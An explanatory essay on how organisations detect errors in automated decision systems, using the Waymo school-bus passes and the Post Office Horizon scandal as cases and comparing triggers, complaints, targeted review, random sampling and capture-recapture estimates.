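Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. In 2024, the Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who don't stop. The cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by drivers of all kinds, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 before, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

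On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and along its side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), listed only that incident and no reports from the manufacturer. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it highly likely that there had been other such incidents.

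The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin district to review its own footage. Its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo cars, according to the district's assistant police chief, quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November, the district had found 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

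At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove about 25 million miles over those weeks. A reviewer who watched 1,000 of those miles, chosen at random, would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing any of the 19 cases. The cameras caught them because they record exactly the moments when a mistake could kill a child. But someone still had to think of searching the footage for Waymo cars, and that happened only after a report from another city.

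Waymo gave its own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents. The company therefore had its own working channel for finding these errors. It installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

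That explanation does not fit all the cases. The release reached most cars only in mid-September, but the Austin district had videos of illegal passes from the first week of classes in August. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 cases the district had found. Either some cars passed buses for other reasons, or the fault was older than Waymo believed.

In its letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin district said that five cases had occurred after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during the hours when buses carry children, and Waymo refused. Some cars did not receive the updates until 17 November, so five cases in two weeks were not clear evidence that the updates had failed, but Waymo had given its assurance before every car had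 them.

Waymo announced a recall in early December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. The company said it knew of no collisions from the fault and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test that month. Two or three more illegal passes followed, and the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026.

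One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Fixing the software error that wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus could not have prevented this case. A complaint channel picks up harmful outcomes whatever their cause, so it can show that a problem has continued after engineers have fixed the fault they knew about.

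In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fleet was growing and many more people were watching for such incidents, so this does not show that the cars became worse. The inquiry is not a finding that the correction failed, and NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

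Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and because a citation requires a camera or a police officer to have seen the car.

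### Complaints about the Post Office's Horizon system

In Austin, the district had video evidence that the company could not easily dispute. The people who complained about Horizon, the accounting system in Britain's post offices, had much less evidence. Fujitsu built the system, and the Post Office introduced it from 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed contractors who run branches, used it to record sales and balance their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually required the subpostmaster to pay it.

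Many subpostmasters rang the Post Office's helpline about shortfalls they could not explain. Some later testified that staff had told them nobody else was having this problem. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office had evidence from the helpline calls, but it treated each complaint as a sign of the caller's dishonesty or incompetence and did not ask why so many people were reporting the same problem.

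Complaints revealed at least one fault that the Post Office had missed. In 2013, the forensic accountants Second Sight reported on two Horizon defects, which had affected 62 and 14 branches respectively. The Post Office learned of the second only when it recurred a year after it first appeared and a subpostmaster reported an unexplained shortfall. A check of the accounts of 100 branches chosen at random from about 12,000 would have had an 11% chance of including any of those 14.

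When 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, its expert witness in the trial about Horizon's reliability, Robert Worden, argued from statistics that software faults were too rare to explain more than a very small part of the claimants' losses. Mr Justice Fraser rejected this argument in the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) because the calculation depended on assumptions that the evidence did not support. He found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times, and that the version in use before 2010 was not remotely robust. An appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the faults and the years they occurred.

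Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, concluded that a party needs a realistic case supported by careful expert and factual evidence. They were the subpostmasters' barristers, so they had an interest in that reading, but the judge himself compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat.

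Even a correct calculation that faults were rare would not have shown whether a fault caused a particular subpostmaster's shortfall. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce a monthly account for 20 years, about 2.9 million accounts, and a software fault creates a false shortfall in one account in 100,000. The average branch would have a 0.24% chance of being affected over that period, but there would still be about 29 false shortfalls. The subpostmasters who suffered them would be far more likely than others to complain or sue, so those who complain or sue are not a random sample, and the average risk for all branches does not apply to them.

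The useful comparison is with the other possible explanations for a shortfall. If b is the share of accounts in which a software fault creates an unexplained shortfall, and t is the share in which theft or a mistake at the branch does, the chance that a given shortfall came from the software is

b/(b + t).

If b is 1 in 100,000 and t is 2 in 100,000, that chance is one in three. Software faults are very rare in this example, but so is theft. Someone who looked only at b could believe the odds against a software fault were 100,000 to one and send an innocent person to prison.

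In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal.

### Legal duties to report incidents

Some laws require companies to report harm themselves, so that regulators do not have to wait for a complaint. Each law's definition of an incident determines what companies must report. For instance, NHTSA requires operators of automated cars to report certain crashes, but passing a school bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash. This may be one reason the regulator first learned of the Atlanta case from the media.

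The EU's AI Act defines reportable incidents more broadly. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many that help decide on benefits, credit or jobs, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights also count, so a discriminatory refusal of benefits could be reportable even if nobody was physically hurt.

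The provider has to report the incident once it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies this reporting duty from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and credit. Postponing the rules that define those systems would also leave the reporting duty with little to cover until those rules apply.

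The time limits start only when the provider becomes aware of an incident. A software company seldom deals with the people its system affects, so it usually depends on the organisation that uses the system to pass on what those people report. If the Post Office had been under such a duty, its helpline staff would have had to recognise the calls about shortfalls as possible software faults before Fujitsu had anything to report.

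## What each kind of review catches for the same number of reviews

Triggers, complaints and random draws can each find errors that the others miss, but they all take up reviewers' time. Suppose the agency has time for 10,000 reviews a year, or about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. If it picks all 10,000 decisions at random, its reviewers will find on average one catastrophic error every ten years, although 100 occur each year.

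The table shows another way to use the same 10,000 reviews. The numbers of errors found are illustrative and do not come from a real agency.

| How the agency picks decisions | Reviews | Catastrophic errors found | Reviews per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict trigger flags them | 5,000 | 50 | 100 |
| An error would do the most harm | 1,500 | 20 | 75 |
| A complaint points to them | 500 | 15 | 33 |
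| At random | 3,000 | 0.03 | 100,000 |

The first three rows add up to 85, but some errors will appear in more than one row. If the three channels miss errors independently, the share that all three miss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.34, so the agency finds about 66 of the 100.

These assumptions are demanding. To find 50 errors among 5,000 flags, the trigger needs a false alarm rate of about 0.05%, far lower than the hospital triggers achieved. The second row assumes that a fifth of the catastrophic errors are in 0.015% of the decisions. But the total does not depend heavily on any one channel. It falls to 62 if complaints reveal 6% of the errors instead of 15%, to 49 if the trigger finds only 25 errors, and to 32 if the trigger finds none.

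### When the same errors escape every channel

Independence between the channels matters more than any single channel's success rate. If the software merges two people's records, the merged file may not set off the trigger, the decision may look routine, and the person affected may never learn what happened. The next table shows what happens when some of the 100 errors are hidden from all three channels in this way.

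| Hidden errors | Total found if the channels still find 50, 20 and 15 | Total found if they find 50%, 20% and 15% of the other errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 66 |
| 25 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 55 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 33 |

In the middle column, each channel finds as many errors as before, but the channels increasingly find the same ones. The right-hand column is the more likely outcome if the agency worked out its success rates from errors it already knew about, because known errors would not include any of the hidden kind. Its managers would then expect to find 66 errors but find 33.

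More reviews of the same kind would help little. With 50 hidden errors, even a trigger that caught all the others could not raise the total caught above 50. To catch more, the agency would need to use different information, such as court or hospital records.

### Choosing decisions by the harm an error would do

A trigger flags decisions that are likely to be wrong, while targeted review covers decisions in which an error would do great harm, even if one is unlikely.

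Suppose 2% of the agency's changes to payment dates are wrong, and each mistake does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 2 units per decision. If 0.1% of its prosecution decisions are wrong and each mistake does 1,000,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 1,000 units per decision. Reviewing a prosecution decision therefore prevents 500 times as much harm on average as reviewing a payment date change, even though the prosecution decision is 20 times less likely to be wrong.

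When nobody can undo the harm, the review has to come before the decision takes effect. The EDPS considers this the stage when human oversight can matter most. Holding back 10 million decisions would defeat the purpose of automation, but 1,500 a year is about six per working day, and one full-time reviewer could spend an hour on each. If the agency also ran its trigger before decisions took effect, the two channels together would stop 60 of the 100 errors. Complaints would reveal another six after the harm had begun.

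For critical decisions, the EDPS also describes the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the first person's work. In one version, the two reviewers decide without seeing each other's answers. If each misses one catastrophic error in five, both will miss one in 25, provided their misses are unrelated.

Reviewers who rarely see an error also become less alert. Airports counter this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells screeners whether they spotted them. The agency could plant wrong decisions among its reviewers' files in the same way. Doing so would also show how many the reviewers miss.

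Targeted review fails when an error's severity is not visible in advance, as with the missing £40 that leads to an eviction. If the 1,500 decisions that look most serious contain only five catastrophic errors instead of 20, the agency's total falls from 66 to 60.

The agency can catch some of these cases by reviewing them again later. A shortfall in a post office's Horizon accounts was a routine entry until the Post Office decided to prosecute someone over it. An agency that cannot predict which of its 10 million decisions will lead to a prosecution can still recheck the decisions behind each proposed prosecution. Rechecking does not help when the harm follows without any further decision by the agency, such as when someone falls ill because a payment did not arrive.

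### Mistakes that a model makes with confidence

Many automated systems give each decision a confidence score, so reviewers can save effort by checking only the decisions with the lowest scores. This finds plenty of errors, but they tend to be close calls. It misses the errors that a model makes with high confidence, which machine learning researchers call "unknown unknowns".

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), studied software that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contained any. If the software caught 95% of the pages that did, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one it had missed.

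The researchers instead paid participants to find pages that the software would misclassify, and paid more for errors it made with higher confidence. At first, most participants submitted harmless pages that the software had flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers then made finding missed hate speech a separate task. In the final version, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample spread evenly across the confidence scores. For a second system, which detected adult content, more than 25% of submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 16% of sampled pages. In a quarter of the errors that participants found, the software had classified the page as harmless with complete confidence.

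The comparison makes the players look somewhat more successful than they were, because it leaves out the pages they looked at but did not submit. Their success rate also doesn't measure how often the software fails in ordinary use. But the errors had common patterns, which revealed whole categories of page that the software handled badly. An agency could similarly pay people who know its rules to invent claims that its software would get wrong.

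Software can also guide the search for errors. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours, and it then confidently labelled white dogs as cats. Their method sorts cases into groups with similar features and confidence scores and checks one case from each group. It then spends more checks on the groups where errors turn up, while still occasionally checking the less explored groups. On the image test, the method did better than checking cases at random or starting with those the classifier was least confident about.

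The method relies on errors forming clusters that the recorded features can identify. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that if the features do not distinguish the errors, no such method can beat a blind search. They could also check a fifth of the cases, whereas the agency can check one decision in 1,000. The agency's catastrophic errors are so rare that a guided search might never find the first one, which it needs to guide later checks.

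In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, Galici, Käser and colleagues (2022) found that confident mistakes were also a critical problem in software that predicts which students will struggle, where they could lead a teacher not to help a student who needed it.

### What the random reviews still do

The agency's 3,000 random reviews will find a catastrophic error about once in 33 years, so the main reason to do them is that they still measure ordinary errors without bias. With 3,000 reviews, the agency can estimate its 1% error rate to within 0.36 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for 10,000 reviews.

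Auditors cannot use the other 7,000 reviews for that estimate, because the agency picked those decisions for being unusual. If 5% of those decisions contained an ordinary error, pooling all 10,000 reviews would give an error rate of 3.8%, nearly four times the true rate. Auditors can correct for this only if they know each decision's chance of selection, as in importance sampling.

Random reviews also find common errors that nobody thought to flag. If a software update causes one decision in 1,000 to underpay someone with a certain kind of pension, a random sample of 3,000 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors. Random reviews can also reveal drift, a gradual change in the error rate. The agency would probably notice if the rate doubled from one year to the next, but it could easily miss a rise from 1% to 1.5%.

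Tax authorities have long run random and targeted audits together. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random audits to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and far more numerous targeted audits to recover money. The random audits also supply data for a model that helps choose the targeted ones, so cutting random audits can eventually make the targeting worse.

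GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) describes how the IRS has redesigned its research audits. For the 2021 tax year, the IRS selected 1,500 returns at random from all returns and another 2,500 that were likely to produce a large change in tax. The random sample used to be about 15,000 returns a year, and officials told GAO that smaller samples make the tax gap estimate less certain. The number of sampled claims for a tax credit for low-paid workers has fallen from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500, which alone more than doubles the margin of error for those claims.

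Random selection does not correct for what auditors overlook. According to GAO, the IRS raises its estimate of the tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion to account for underpayments its examiners failed to detect.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the returns that the IRS had audited at random for 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. They then selected 600 returns a year with each of several methods and could compare every estimate with the true average underpayment.

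| How the method chose returns | Underpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 15% | 53% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 9% | 37% |
| The same, with a 10% random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 8% | 38% |
| At random, with better odds for risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31% | 38% |

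Pure targeting found more than three times as much money as random selection, but its estimate of the average underpayment was 16% off. Making a tenth of the audits random cut that bias by more than half but reduced the money found by about 5%.

The method in the last row grouped returns by predicted risk, drew more of them from the riskier groups, and weighted the results to correct for this. It removed almost all the bias and still found nearly as much money as pure targeting. But its estimates varied so much that a single one would often have been further from the truth than a biased estimate. Henderson and colleagues still consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public purposes. An agency relying on a biased estimate would not know how large the bias was without a random sample to compare it with.

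### Estimating what two channels both missed

When two channels search the same decisions, the overlap between their findings can show roughly how many errors both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks.

Suppose the trigger finds 60 catastrophic errors and complaints reveal 40, of which 24 are on both lists. The trigger found 24 of the 40 errors that people complained about, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the others, its 60 errors are 60% of the total, so there are about 100. In general, the estimate is

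N = n₁ × n₂/m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each channel and m is the number found by both. Here it gives 60 × 40/24 = 100. The two channels together found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different errors, so both missed about 24.

This takes far fewer reviews than searching the unflagged decisions at random, but the estimate is imprecise. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a slightly corrected version of the formula and gives its standard error. For the agency's figures, that version gives an estimate of 99 errors in total, with a 95% interval from about 81 to 117. The interval is much wider when fewer errors appear on both lists. If the trigger found 50 errors, complaints revealed 15 and seven were on both lists, it would run from 58 to 144. The agency would already have found 58 errors, so it could not rule out having found them all.

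The estimate also assumes that the channels find errors independently. Suppose there were another 50 errors that neither channel could find. The lists would still contain 60 and 40 errors, with 24 in common, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 150. Statisticians call this positive dependence, because each channel is more likely to miss an error that the other missed. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that positive dependence is common in public health data and makes the estimates too low.

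Even mild dependence between samples can make capture-recapture underestimate how much they missed. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) gives an example with three samples, in which people in the first sample had a 60% chance of being in the second, compared with 50% for everyone else. The samples missed 12.5% of the population, but the method estimated only 4.6%.

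Two automated checks are especially likely to miss the same kinds of errors. *What Prediction Markets Can See* used two classifiers to look for a certain kind of market in a sample of 2,000. They flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 91. Because the classifiers probably missed some of the same markets, the paper uses that estimate only to diagnose their failures, not as the true total.

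Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If people complain mainly about errors that the trigger cannot detect, the two lists will share few errors. With only ten shared errors, the formula would give a total of 240, even if the true number was 100. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If the agency filed complaints under different reference numbers and recognised only 12 of the 24 shared errors, its estimate would double to 200.

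Both lists must also count the same thing. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* compared hospital record reviews with complaints, legal claims and staff incident reports. The record reviews found 441 patients with adverse events, and 348 patients were the subject of some kind of report, but only 16 were in both groups. The formula would give a meaningless total of about 9,600 patients, because many of the reports may not have concerned an adverse event.

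Capture-recapture can still show that a reporting channel misses many cases. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* applied it to kidney injuries caused by medicines in France. The researchers' own patient group included 75% of the estimated cases, and the national reporting database included 6.1%. According to *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, comparing three or more sources is better than comparing two because it helps deal with dependence between them. But adding a third source does not reveal the cases that never reach any source.

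### What official bodies advise

The EDPS gives the most direct advice on sampling, although its paper does not interpret the law. It recommends samples that represent different groups of people, and more review when the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also recommends that organisations use their findings to update the system and train staff, and that they be open about how they sample. However, research on unknown unknowns suggests that extra review of low-confidence decisions will find many errors but miss those the system makes confidently.

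The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more tentative. Its report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. The report lists as open questions whether monitoring should depend on risk, how often it should happen, and how to balance automated checks with human ones.

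Their report also collects practitioners' doubts about each channel. Some participants said automated feedback requests tend to attract only unhappy users, and incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. Others mentioned the "streetlight effect", in which people look for problems where data are easiest to get. For the agency, that would mean studying its decision log closely and neglecting harm that the log does not record.

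According to Matthew Arthurs's opinion article *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026), older NIST guidance is more specific and recommends that organisations record reported errors, complaints and staff overrides of the system. Arthurs also cites a bulletin in which US state insurance regulators say that controls should be proportionate to the harm a decision could do to consumers. He suggests that a software change, a rise in complaints or a spike in overrides should automatically prompt more review. None of this guidance covers how many reviews to give each channel.

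### Objections about cost and bias

The same number of reviews can take different amounts of time. A flagged or high-stakes file may take half an hour to check properly. At that rate, the 7,000 targeted reviews would take 3,500 hours and the random ones another 500, for a total of 4,000 hours, more than twice the hours originally budgeted. If the agency received 100,000 complaints a year and spent one minute on each to find the 500 most serious, the sorting would add about 1,700 hours.

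With the sorting included, the mixed approach would take about 5,700 hours to find 66 catastrophic errors, or 86 hours each, compared with about 17,000 hours each for purely random review. It is much more efficient, but only if the agency has the staff to follow up what it flags. GovExec (2026) reports that, after staff cuts, an IRS official said the agency might stop using one AI model that prioritises returns for audit, because there might be nobody to carry out the audits.

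If the agency used the 3,000 random reviews for a looser trigger that found 55 errors instead of 50, its total would rise from 66 to 69. In that case, keeping the random sample means missing about three catastrophic errors a year. An agency could reasonably cut the sample to 1,000, but its margin of error for ordinary errors would grow to 0.6 percentage points, and its chance of finding a new error that affects one decision in 1,000 would fall from 95% to 63%.

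Critics also object that targeting can be unfair. When a model is trained on past targeted reviews, most of the errors in its data come from where reviewers have already looked, so it may keep sending them back there. To avoid this bias, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a study of fairness in IRS audits, trained its models on 71,900 random audits instead of the roughly 792,000 targeted ones that were also available.

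Targeting can also concentrate audits on one group for no benefit. In tests by Henderson and colleagues, a method that favoured returns with uncertain predictions audited more high-income people than pure targeting did, but recovered no more money. Random audits also impose burdens, since more than half found little or nothing wrong.

For a benefits agency, the greater danger may be too little review. A tax audit burdens the person selected, but reviewing a refused claim may correct a mistake that hurt the claimant. If the trigger works poorly for people who do not speak the main language, errors in their cases will go uncorrected more often. The random sample can help reveal this only if it includes enough of their cases. If they make up 5% of claimants, 3,000 random reviews will include about 150 of their cases and perhaps one or two ordinary errors. To measure a 1% error rate for that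 group to within 0.6 points, the agency would need about 1,000 random reviews of their cases alone.
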